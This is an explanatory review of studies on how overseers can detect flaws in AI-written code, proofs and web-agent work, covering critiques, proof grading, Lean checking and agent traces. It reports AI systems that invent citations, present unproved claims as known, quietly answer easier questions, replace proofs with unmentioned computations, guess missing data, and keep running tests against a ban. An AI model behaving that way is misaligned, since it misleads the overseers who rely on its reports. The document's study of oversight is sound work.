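The figures from Yan and colleagues hardly support their conclusion that explanations help most with flaws that have a local fix, such as failing to clean up text before it goes into a web page. They expect less benefit for flaws that need coordinated changes, such as unsafe settings for reading XML, a common data format. Averaged over the models, explanations reduced the web-page flaw by 2.2 points more than bare warnings did, and the XML flaw by 2.0 points more. The difference was only 0.4 points for command injection, which Yan and colleagues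 also describe as having a local fix. Most types of flaw had about 50 tasks, so two points is one program per model.

CodeQL both found the flaws and judged the repairs, so a repair would count as a success if the warning went away, even if the program no longer worked or the flaw was still there but undetected. All eight models are also old by now, and GPT-4o is the most capable of them.

### Coding agents with and without execution

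Modern coding agents can read a whole project, edit several files and run tests any number of times. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied CodeRabbit) studied how much running tests helps. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent the project's code and a written report of the problem, and official tests check whether the repair works.

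Three agents attempted every task under five sets of rules, ranging from a ban on running the project's code to no limit. The table compares these two extremes. Its last column gives the share of tasks on which an agent with no limit changed its code after a test run.

| Agent and model | Solved without running code | Solved with no limit | Changed code after a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 63.5% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
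| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 73.5% | 74.0% | 31.0% |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 45.6% |

The two stronger agents solved most of these tasks using only a written report and the code. These bug reports are much like critiques, and many include an example that triggers the problem. This is probably the best evidence so far that a written description is enough to fix a large share of real bugs, at least for a capable model with access to the whole project.

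The models may instead have remembered the published fixes from their training. Lin and colleagues point out that a model's repairs with and without execution were usually different, which rules out simple recitation but not a vaguer memory. They also note that the Qwen model's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the tasks. But Verified is a selection of older tasks whose fixes were already public, so the model may still have seen them.

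The ban, which consisted of an instruction and missing software, was also imperfect. Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and sometimes succeeded. When the researchers blocked test commands outright on 100 tasks, it solved 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. The differences are all small enough to be chance, but the experiment is too small to rule out a benefit of several points from running code. Claude Code did, however, use less than half as much text and about half the time when it couldn't run code.

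Changing code after a run didn't often change the outcome. Across all three agents, 29 failures became successes with execution, and 24 successes became failures. Some of this is surely luck, since an agent can also get different results when it repeats a task under the same rules. Running code didn't help more with complicated bugs either. On the 13 Verified tasks whose official fix changed at least four separate places, Claude Code solved six without running code and three with it, though 13 tasks are too few to show that running code does harm.

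On tasks that Claude Code and Codex failed both with and without execution, they usually found roughly where the problem was but made the wrong change. They edited at least one correct file 84% to 91% of the time, and being able to run code barely affected this, so localisation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

The agents' own tests often failed to reveal that a repair was wrong. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed under both rules and in which it had run tests after its first edit. At least one of these runs passed in 65 of 80 cases for Claude Code and in all 52 for Codex. This is a lenient measure, because the passing test may have had little to do with the bug. But it shows how an agent can run code, see a test pass and submit a wrong repair.

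Guo and colleagues found a large benefit when they gave reviewers the results of official tests, which come from people who know the correct behaviour. The contrast suggests that the value of running a test depends mostly on who chose it. The model may learn something new about the program's purpose from a failed official test, whereas a test it wrote itself can only check the program against the model's own idea of that purpose. A good written explanation can also supply such information, for example that the newest reading should count towards an average.

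Some bugs probably can't be repaired without running the program, however good the explanation is. Lin and colleagues mention slow code, where someone has to measure which part takes the time, and security flaws that appear only while a program is running. The version-dependent `sum()` bug is another example. None of these experiments tests such bugs separately, so we can't infer from them how often a model would fail to repair one from an explanation alone.

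## Flawed solutions to olympiad problems

An overseer has to check a proof written in ordinary language by reading it and deciding whether each step follows from the ones before it, unless someone translates the proof into a form that a computer can check. Mathematical olympiads, competitions in which contestants write full proofs, are convenient for studying this. Experts give each solution 0 to 7 points using a marking scheme, which lists what each part of the proof is worth, so researchers can compare a model's grade with an expert's. Most studies score only the model's grade. A reader can tell from a 6 that something small is wrong, but not what it is.

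### Errors worth a set number of points

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test called Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They took a correct solution to each problem and matched its parts with the items in the marking scheme. Then they picked a target grade at random and planted errors that should lower the solution to that grade. Errors in a foundational step lose more points because later steps depend on it. Two experts graded each of the 48 flawed solutions separately and then agreed on a final grade.

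Models graded the solutions in two settings. In one, they also received a correct reference solution and the marking scheme. In the other, they had only the problem and the solution to be graded, which is closer to the position of an overseer assessing new work.

The researchers print one flawed solution in full, to Problem 1. Given positive whole numbers k and d, contestants must prove that for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. Each digit in base 2n counts a power of 2n, just as each digit in base 10 counts a power of ten. For example, if n = 5 and k = 2, the base is 10 and nᵏ is 25, whose digits are both greater than 1.

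The flawed solution goes like this:

1. It claims that any odd n greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) is large enough.
2. It numbers the digits from the right, starting at 0. To get digit i, it takes the remainder when nᵏ⁻ⁱ is divided by 2ⁱ⁺¹n, divides that remainder by 2ⁱ and rounds down. (For 25 in base 10, digit 1 is 5 / 2 rounded down, which is 2.)
3. It shows that the remainder is a multiple of n, and that it isn't zero because n is odd. The remainder is therefore at least n.
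4. Digit i is therefore at least n / 2ⁱ rounded down, which is greater than d because n is so large. This holds for digits 0 to k − 1, and the solution ends there.

Every step is correct, but the solution loses one point for leaving out a necessary fact. A critique could read: "You check digits 0 to k − 1 of nᵏ but never show that these are all the digits; add that nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ." A reader can confirm the omission by looking through a few lines.

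No counterexample can support this critique, because the missing fact is true. The critique convinces only a reader who agrees that a complete proof should state the fact, and many mathematicians would fill it in without noticing. The marking scheme settles the question by explicitly withholding the point from proofs that omit it.

### How closely models agree with experts

Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement mainly with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared difference between two graders' grades for the same solutions. The denominator is the average squared difference over all possible pairings of one grader's grades with the other's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

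Suppose experts give three solutions 0, 3 and 6 points, and a model gives them 4, 3 and 7. The squared differences are 16, 0 and 1, which average 5.67. Over all nine pairings of an expert grade with a model grade, the average is 11.67. Kappa is 1 − 5.67 / 11.67, or about 0.51. If the model had given the first solution 2 points instead of 4, kappa would be 0.86, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. A model that gave every solution 7 points would have a kappa of 0.

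The two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. The researchers treat 0.70 as acceptable, following guidance on automated scoring in education. In the main comparison, no model reached that level even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The experts differed by 0.62 points on average, while even the best models were off by more than 1.2.

Small differences in kappa mean little with only 48 solutions to six problems. The best model score, 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, may not really be worse than the experts' 0.76. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored well above the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The drop to 0.53 is less likely to be due to chance. The models tested, which also included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, and current ones probably grade better.

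The models did somewhat better when another model had planted the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 altered 48 solutions to the same problems, and kappa on these was 0.07 higher on average. Tests with model-planted errors may therefore make AI critics look a little too good.

### Describing a fatal error and awarding the points anyway

The marking scheme improved agreement for most models, but it inflated their grades. Averaged over 14 models, grades were 1.48 points too high with the marking scheme and reference solution, and 0.51 points too low without them.

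One planted error, in Problem 6, shows how this happens. The problem is to share out cupcakes so that each person's share is worth at least 1 by their own scores. The correct solution links people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about pairing people with things. The flawed solution instead links people to single cupcakes that they score at 1 or more. This fails when there is one person and two cupcakes worth 0.5 each. Giving that person both cupcakes makes a share worth 1, but the flawed solution links them to neither.

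The experts gave this solution 0 points. Without the marking scheme, GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 0.75 and correctly identified the faulty definition as the fatal flaw. With the marking scheme, it gave an average of 5.62, though it still wrote that the definition was wrong and took off points for that item. It gave partial credit for the use of Hall's theorem because the theorem was the right one to use, even though it wrote that this step relied on the wrong definition.

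An overseer who read GPT-5 Mini's comments would learn of the fatal error, but one who saw only the grade would think the proof was nearly complete. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to smaller models, which they think treat each item of the marking scheme separately. But Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model, did the same on a solution to Problem 6, typically giving it 6 points where the experts gave 0.

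Gemini 3 Pro also gave full marks to a solution to Problem 5 that the experts had graded 5. In one attempt it identified an off-by-one error in an index, but described it as "a minor typographical error". When the researchers prompted it to defend a grade of 5, it described the same slip as "a critical algebraic error" that left a gap in the proof. Both descriptions locate the error, but the reader has to work out whether the rest of the proof is valid once the index is corrected.

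That request was part of a method in which a model argues for each of the eight possible grades and then rates the arguments. The method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Grading each solution 16 times and taking the most common grade had not helped, because the 16 grades usually agreed with one another. Arguing for a low grade seems to make a model give more weight to a foundational error. The method is also deliberately strict and picks the lower grade in a tie, which is how it reached the right grade on the Problem 5 solution, where the arguments for 5 and 7 were rated equally high.

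### Proofs that look complete

While the errors in Trojan-Bench are planted, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that models made on their own. The researchers collected 435 solutions by three models to 145 competition problems, had experts grade them, and built an AI grader called ProofGrader. ProofGrader runs OpenAI's o3 five times, each time with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median grade. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, and 78% were within one point.

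Here the extra material lowered o3's grades from an average of 0.92 points too high to almost exactly right. The result likely differs from Trojan-Bench's because each planted solution there is an edited copy of the correct one, so it matches the marking scheme item by item even where the mathematics is wrong. A model's own failed attempt is less likely to match so well. The two studies also used different models and instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

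To find out why ProofGrader fails, Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of its five runs differed from the expert's grade by two points or more. When its grade was too high, the cause was often a well-organised proof with a false central claim. In one case, o3's solution contained several correct calculations, but o3 rewrote a key condition wrongly and so concluded that a range of values always met it. The solution's lemmas and sections resembled the marking scheme, and ProofGrader gave it a high grade.

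ProofGrader also tended to treat a fatal gap as a missing detail. One solution, by DeepSeek-R1, claimed without proof that a function is never negative. The function is negative for some inputs, and the whole argument depends on the claim, but ProofGrader described the error as a lack of justification and gave partial credit. An author told only that the claim is unjustified might try to prove it. Giving a pair of numbers for which the function is negative would show the author that the claim can't be proved.

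Ma and colleagues quote one sentence that exposed a false claim in o3's solution to a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for university students. The problem concerns sums such as a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, where the coefficients are whole numbers and each X is 1 or −1 with probability p each, and otherwise 0. When o3 graded this solution without extra material, it gave 7 points and described the proof as "essentially correct". When it also had the reference solution and marking scheme, it gave 1 point and wrote that the "log-concavity inequality fails when |a_i| > 1".

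A list of probabilities is log-concave if the square of each entry is at least the product of the entries on either side. Take p = 1/4 and a single term. If its coefficient is 1, the values −1, 0 and 1 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the list is log-concave because (1/2)² is more than 1/4 × 1/4. If the coefficient is 2, the values from −2 to 2 have probabilities 1/4, 0, 1/2, 0 and 1/4, and the list is not log-concave because 0² is less than 1/2 × 1/4. The model's sentence indicates where to look for a counterexample, and adding this one would have let a reader confirm the error in a minute.

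The Putnam solution seems to be typical of the proofs that mislead a grader with no reference. Of the 20 solutions where the extra material changed o3's grade most, 80% combined polished presentation with a fundamental logical error. Without the extra material, o3 also overgraded solutions by an average of 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself. Overseers are most likely to need help with such problems and will rarely have a reference solution for them.

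ProofGrader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, with 12.2% of its grades more than one point too low and 10.8% more than one point too high. It marked down correct proofs because the author had first tried and abandoned a wrong approach, and it sometimes penalised one error twice. In one geometry solution, a mislabelled point led it to treat everything that followed as unproven. Ma and colleagues do not count how many of the 50 cases each failure explains, so it is unclear which failures are most common.

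Part of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from using the same marking scheme. When o3 graded with a newly generated scheme, its average error rose from 0.96 points to about 1.2. Even so, the grades are accurate enough for choosing among proofs. From 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, ProofGrader picked proofs that the experts graded 4.14 on average, close to the 4.62 average for the best available proofs. Repairing a proof, unlike picking one, also requires an explanation of its flaws.

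### Asking about one kind of error at a time

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more specific instructions help a model find errors. The models judged proofs as correct or incorrect without a reference solution or marking scheme. Four smaller open models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but were hardly more likely to reject correct ones.

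The smaller models' explanations had two recurring faults. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and never mentioned the gap. Readers often do this when trying to understand a proof, but it hides the error from the overseer when a critic does it.

The researchers then looked for instructions that would make one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, name the real error. GPT-5 Mini first described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct proof and the grading guidelines, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. Claude Code then wrote and revised instructions until nearly every error had at least one successful instruction. An instruction counted as successful only if GPT-OSS-120B's explanation matched GPT-5 Mini's description, so this part of the study measured the explanation as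 well as the verdict.

The search produced 12 instructions. One tells the model to check whether each "therefore" follows, and another to look for a simple counterexample to every lemma. A third uses the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and to reject the original if it needed real changes. For at least 135 of the 140 proofs, at least one of the 12 instructions led GPT-OSS-120B to name the described error. The best single instruction, which told it to assume that the proof was wrong, did so for 108.

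This shows that a fairly small model can put most of these errors into words, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would do as a critic. The model had 12 chances at each proof, and Claude Code had tuned the instructions on those same proofs. GPT-OSS-120B itself judged whether an explanation matched. The model also often objected to correct proofs, and one of the instructions led it to reject 37% of them. An overseer who rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 attempts produced an objection would therefore reject at least 37% of correct proofs.

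To reduce the false alarms, the researchers had Claude Code search for a set of instructions whose answers could be combined by vote. In the final version, a general instruction runs five times and seven specific ones run once each, and a proof passes if at least eight of the 12 answers are "correct". With this setup, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on one of the three test sets. The improvement seems to come from asking narrow questions separately. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixed set. These later comparisons score only the verdict, so they don't show whether the explanations improved too.

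### Which errors are easiest to convey

None of these studies reports how often models or people catch each kind of error. Ospanov and colleagues do list the types of the 71 errors they planted: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, eight computational slips and six incomplete justifications. They planted logical gaps most often partly because these are easy to control and spot, so harder kinds may be underrepresented.

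The table therefore orders five kinds of error by how much work a reader must do to confirm a good critique. This order is a judgement rather than a measurement. Most of the examples are invented, and two adapt warnings from the instructions that Claude Code wrote.

| Kind of error | Example | What a critique can offer | What the reader still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 7 × 13 = 81 | The correct result, 91 | Whether the proof survives the correction |
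| False lemma | "Cutting one link always splits a network without loops roughly in half" | A hub with nine points attached, which splits into 1 and 9 | Whether the proof needs the lemma in full |
| Misapplied theorem | Cancelling a factor of 2 when comparing remainders after division by 4 | 2 and 6 leave the same remainder, but 1 and 3 don't | What the theorem requires, and whether it holds here |
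| Missing case | A proof for all whole numbers that treats only odd ones | A number that the proof doesn't cover, such as 2 | Whether another part of the proof covers it |
| Unjustified claim | Not showing that nᵏ has at most k digits | A quotation, or the missing sentence | How much a complete proof has to spell out |

The strongest evidence is for ranking unjustified claims last. ProofGrader excused fatal gaps and also objected to omitted trivial steps. Stricter grading doesn't solve this, even for strong models. When Naik and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to check proofs strictly, step by step, it rejected many correct ones, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and on flawed proofs) fell by 27.3 points.

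The evidence for placing false lemmas near the top is weaker. The instruction to look for counterexamples to lemmas led to few false alarms, as expected if counterexamples are hard to fake. It also left many errors undetected, perhaps because many flawed proofs contain no false statement labelled as a lemma. Misapplied theorems and missing cases could easily swap places, since their order depends on how well the reader knows the theorem and how long the proof is.

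An error can also move up the table if the critic does more work. DeepSeek-R1's claim that a function is never negative looks unjustified until someone finds numbers for which it is false. A critic that finds an unsupported claim should therefore try to disprove it before objecting that it lacks a proof.

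## Research-level proofs and machine-checked proofs

Unlike an olympiad problem, a new research question has no marking scheme, and only a few people may know the subject well enough to check a proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten questions that had come up in their own research and whose answers they had not yet published. They gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the mathematician who had set each question commented on the best answers.

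The setters gave no formal grades. Going by their comments, the best answers to two questions were essentially correct, and one of those answers improved on the setter's own solution. The best answers to a third had the right result but a sketchy proof, and the models solved none of the other seven questions.

A second round a few months later did include grades. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and had 30 specialists referee the solutions as they would for a journal. Of 39 solutions, the editors rated five essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. Nine of the rejected solutions came from one system whose developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, so the overall rejection rate is probably too high. Newer models have since proved much harder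 results.

### Where the proofs went wrong

Of the 22 solutions that did not pass, five were openly presented as incomplete, so an overseer would not need a critic to reject them. In eight of the other 17, according to the editors' summaries, a central step relies on a citation that doesn't support it. The referees repeatedly noticed that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and then passed over the hardest one, sometimes with the phrase "standard arguments", so a long and detailed proof may still not justify its hardest step.

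The clearest case is a solution to a geometry problem set by Larry Guth. The solution attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, then deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. Guth would know this at once, and anyone else could confirm it by looking up the cited proposition.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures from the first round into four kinds. Invented citations are the easiest to expose, because a reader can look for the source.

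In the second kind, called premise smuggling, a solution presents an unproved claim as common knowledge. Martin Hairer had asked whether a certain random field from quantum physics has the same probability-zero events after a smooth shift. One answer assumed that the field is equivalent to a simpler one, which is false in three dimensions, and reasoned validly from that assumption to a false conclusion. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would miss the error.

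The third kind of mistake is answering an easier question. Paul Nelson asked for one function that works for every member of a family, but some answers chose a different function for each member. The algebra in such an answer may be perfect, so a reader has to compare the answer with the exact wording of the question to find the mistake. The AI acknowledged in some answers that it had solved a weaker problem, but not in others.

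In the fourth kind, each local step works but the pieces don't fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid had asked whether a surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed in a particular way. The models smoothed it near each corner and each edge, and one solution claimed that the regions around the corners and edges could be chosen not to overlap, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid commented that it was clear from the start that there must be a gap, because the solution never discussed whether the pieces were compatible. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report nearly the opposite, crediting Abouzaid with saying that such a proof looks complete. Finding the exact error still took a careful reading, but an overseer could easily confirm it once somebody else had located it.

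To see how common the first two kinds are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were incorrect and relied on at least one unsupported claim, but none contained a citation that was definitely invented. An automatic search for phrases such as "well-known", with a second model judging the matches, caught unsupported claims in four of the proofs. The other four used no such phrase and mostly applied real mathematical results where they don't hold.

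These counts are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs. One person audited the proofs, the model was far from the strongest available, and the setters had already described such failures on these questions. The many bad citations in the second round suggest that stronger systems may make these mistakes in different proportions. Checking that a cited paper exists also proves little. The automatic citation check "verified" one reference by matching it to a paper on gravitational waves whose author had the same surname.

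### One word in a cited theorem

A fatal error can look small, as it does in a rejected solution to Problem 5 of the second round. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over the possible states that stays the same as time passes. The equation describes something like the temperature along a rod that is randomly disturbed at every point.

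ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can't. Its proof needed absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under a known invariant measure also has probability zero when the system starts from a given state. ChatGPT called this property the "key point" and cited a theorem for it. The proof needs the property for every starting state, but the theorem provides it only for almost every one.

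A simpler process, invented for this report, shows why this matters. A point moves in steps on the line from 0 to 1. If it is at 0 it stays there, and from anywhere else it jumps to a random position, with all positions equally likely. The uniform distribution is invariant, because a jump has probability zero of landing exactly on 0. The required property holds from every starting position except 0, but that one exception makes the conclusion false, because it allows a second invariant distribution in which the point stays at 0 forever.

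To see the flaw, a reader had to know what the cited theorem says and that the exceptional states matter. The editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. Communicating the error is much easier, because a critic could quote the theorem next to the solution's claim and add the example of the moving point. That would show that the argument fails, though not that its conclusion is false. Another system proved the same conclusion with a valid argument, and the referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

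Some research-level errors take far less knowledge to understand. One solution to Guth's problem began with two inequalities between sizes of boxes. A referee pointed out that scaling the boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. Since both sides are positive, neither inequality can hold at every scale, and school algebra is enough to see this.

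Correct proofs can also take a lot of effort to check. One referee called a solution essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Referees of another solution spent a long time on an unproved "fact", decided it was probably true, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

### What a proof checker does

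A proof checker such as Lean can replace much of this reading. A person or an AI writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and reports an error where one doesn't. It would not accept a proof that a result holds for almost every starting state as a proof that it holds for every starting state, because these are different formal statements.

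Checking a proof by machine is roughly like running a program. Everyone who repeats the check gets the same result, and that result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text sounds. But an accepted proof covers every case included in the theorem, while an ordinary test of a program covers only one input.

A checker is useful even when the model that wrote a proof could have recognised its errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a small formal language that software could check. The models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps in isolation.

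Lean's acceptance of a proof does not by itself show that the theorem has been proved, because an author can put the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a proof as successful only if it produced no errors, contained no placeholder and left the theorem's statement unchanged.

A rejection is less informative, because it may reflect trouble with Lean rather than a mathematical mistake. Pu and colleagues tested models on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis. With eight attempts per theorem, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of those from doctoral exams in Lean. Models failed mainly because they cited library results that don't exist or left proofs unfinished. They did considerably better on the same problems in ordinary language.

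### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a bank wants to prove that no withdrawal can leave an account overdrawn. Someone writes this in Lean:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof. The name and the formula both look right, but `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which have no negatives, and subtraction on them stops at zero. With a balance of 20 and a withdrawal of 50, Lean computes 20 − 50 as 0, so the theorem holds. With `Int`, which includes negative whole numbers, the same formula gives −30 and the theorem is false. The `Nat` proof contains no error, but it doesn't cover overdrafts.

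A checker can't find this mistake because it has only the formal statement, so a person or model has to compare the statement with what the author intended. The mistake is easy to explain in a written critique because the values 20 and 50 are enough to demonstrate it. Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof, although the reader must also check the definitions it relies on.

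Pu and colleagues had experts translate each problem into Lean. To check each translation, three other experts independently translated it back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it. A faithful translation sometimes has to include conditions that the original leaves unstated. For example, one exam problem asks for a proof that a closed convex set always contains a point closest to any given point. The Lean version adds the condition that the set is not empty, because an empty set has no closest point.

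Leaving out a condition made that theorem false, so it could not be proved. A translation that adds conditions nothing can satisfy is more dangerous, because it makes the theorem true whatever its conclusion, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Pu and colleagues note that earlier studies found inaccurate translations in existing collections of formal problems, but they don't give a rate, so it is hard to judge how much of a risk this is in ordinary use.

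### Knowing that a result holds and knowing why

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

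OpenAI's algorithm replaces the exponent cn with roughly n × log log n / √(log n). The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, the factor is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still about 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. A reader who learned only that a checked proof had refuted the hypothesis might expect a practical way to solve large 3-SAT problems, but the theorem doesn't establish that one exists.

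The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the result that week in a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's paper to readers who wanted to understand the proof. Fortnow also noted that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Both refute the hypothesis, but an overseer couldn't cite the Lean proof for the exact bound in the paper.

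Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), in the same week. According to the paper's page, Lean has checked the result and the text is mainly AI-generated. The page is also labeled "Human understanding: some parts". So a theorem can be about as certain as mathematics allows even when people understand only some of its proof.

Understanding continued to improve after ETH was shown to be false. A month later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that an even simpler refutation had appeared. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof.

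How much an overseer needs this understanding depends on the decision. A Lean proof whose formal statement matches the theorem is enough for deciding whether to accept the theorem, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network. Those arguments no longer hold, but their conclusions may still be true, and the refutation alone doesn't show which ones are. A readable explanation of the new algorithm gives people a better chance of seeing where else its idea might work.

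### Calculation in place of argument

Being able to run code can also weaken a model's proofs. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied models that could run Python while solving competition problems, which were chosen so that code would be useful but not sufficient.

One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a script to try values up to some limit. It found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is correct, but the search doesn't rule out solutions above that limit.

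A short argument would have turned the model's calculation into a complete proof. If n is the smallest number, the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The second bound minus the first is (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive when n is greater than 6. The sum is therefore too large for every n above 6, and a search only has to cover n from 1 to 6.

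Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared seven models with and without the tool on 1,000 problems. They judged the reasoning only where the final answer was correct. The table shows how often each model was correct, the share of steps in the reference solutions that its solutions left out, and how often a GPT-5 judge preferred the reasoning in the solution written without the tool.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with tool | Steps left out, without and with tool | Judge preferred no tool |
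|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0%, 28.7% | 45.7%, 49.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6%, 27.0% | 48.1%, 49.9% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1%, 64.4% | 45.5%, 47.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5%, 71.9% | 38.8%, 43.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3%, 25.1% | 54.2%, 56.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4%, 45.7% | 40.2%, 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0%, 40.5% | 50.9%, 52.8% | 41.3% |

With the tool, models made fewer errors in algebra and arithmetic. In nearly all cases they made more errors of logic and strategy and more unsupported assumptions. A smaller share of their solutions was free of errors. An overseer who checked the calculations would therefore see an improvement, but rerunning the code wouldn't reveal the remaining errors.

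The harm looks modest, and the table doesn't fully support a simple link between tool use and bad reasoning. Claude Opus 4 used the tool on 99.8% of problems, more than any other model, yet the judge preferred the solutions it wrote with the tool. A solution that takes a different but valid route from the reference also counts as leaving out steps. Models also solved more problems with the tool, so their correct solutions may include ones to harder problems, where steps are easier to miss.

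The researchers also read 70 solutions that had correct answers but looked especially suspicious on their other measures, and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. Because they chose the most suspicious cases, this figure does not estimate the rate for solutions in general. Weaker models' solutions often included phrases that hinted at the replacement, such as "systematic checks show". GPT-5 tended to use a computed result in place of a derivation without mentioning it, which gives a reader less reason to ask for the missing argument.

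Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints made the judge prefer its reasoning in 52.7% of comparisons with its usual tool-assisted solutions. But its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its score without the tool. Training it on pairs of better and worse explanations made the judge prefer the new solutions 58.2% of the time and raised accuracy slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%.

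## People checking the written trace of a web agent

An overseer who returns after a web agent has finished has its answer and a trace, which records its plans, actions and observations. The trace doesn't contain everything the overseer needs to judge the work, because the agent works on websites that the overseer may never have opened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes from an agent's answer and trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

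The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can control a browser, run code and handle files. One panel shows the task, the agent's plan, a short description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other shows the browser live and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. Clicking an icon next to an action brings up the matching screenshot. A final summary appears with the answer. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. The interface's text describes what the agent did without critiquing it, so the overseer has to work out whether anything went wrong.

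In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, since people who delegate work usually do something else in the meantime. Participants could change the plan and try again, so a wrong outcome is a failure of both the agent and the participant.

| Task | Wrong outcomes | A mistake behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed more items than the cart held |
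| Save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll to the appetizer section |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price it couldn't find |

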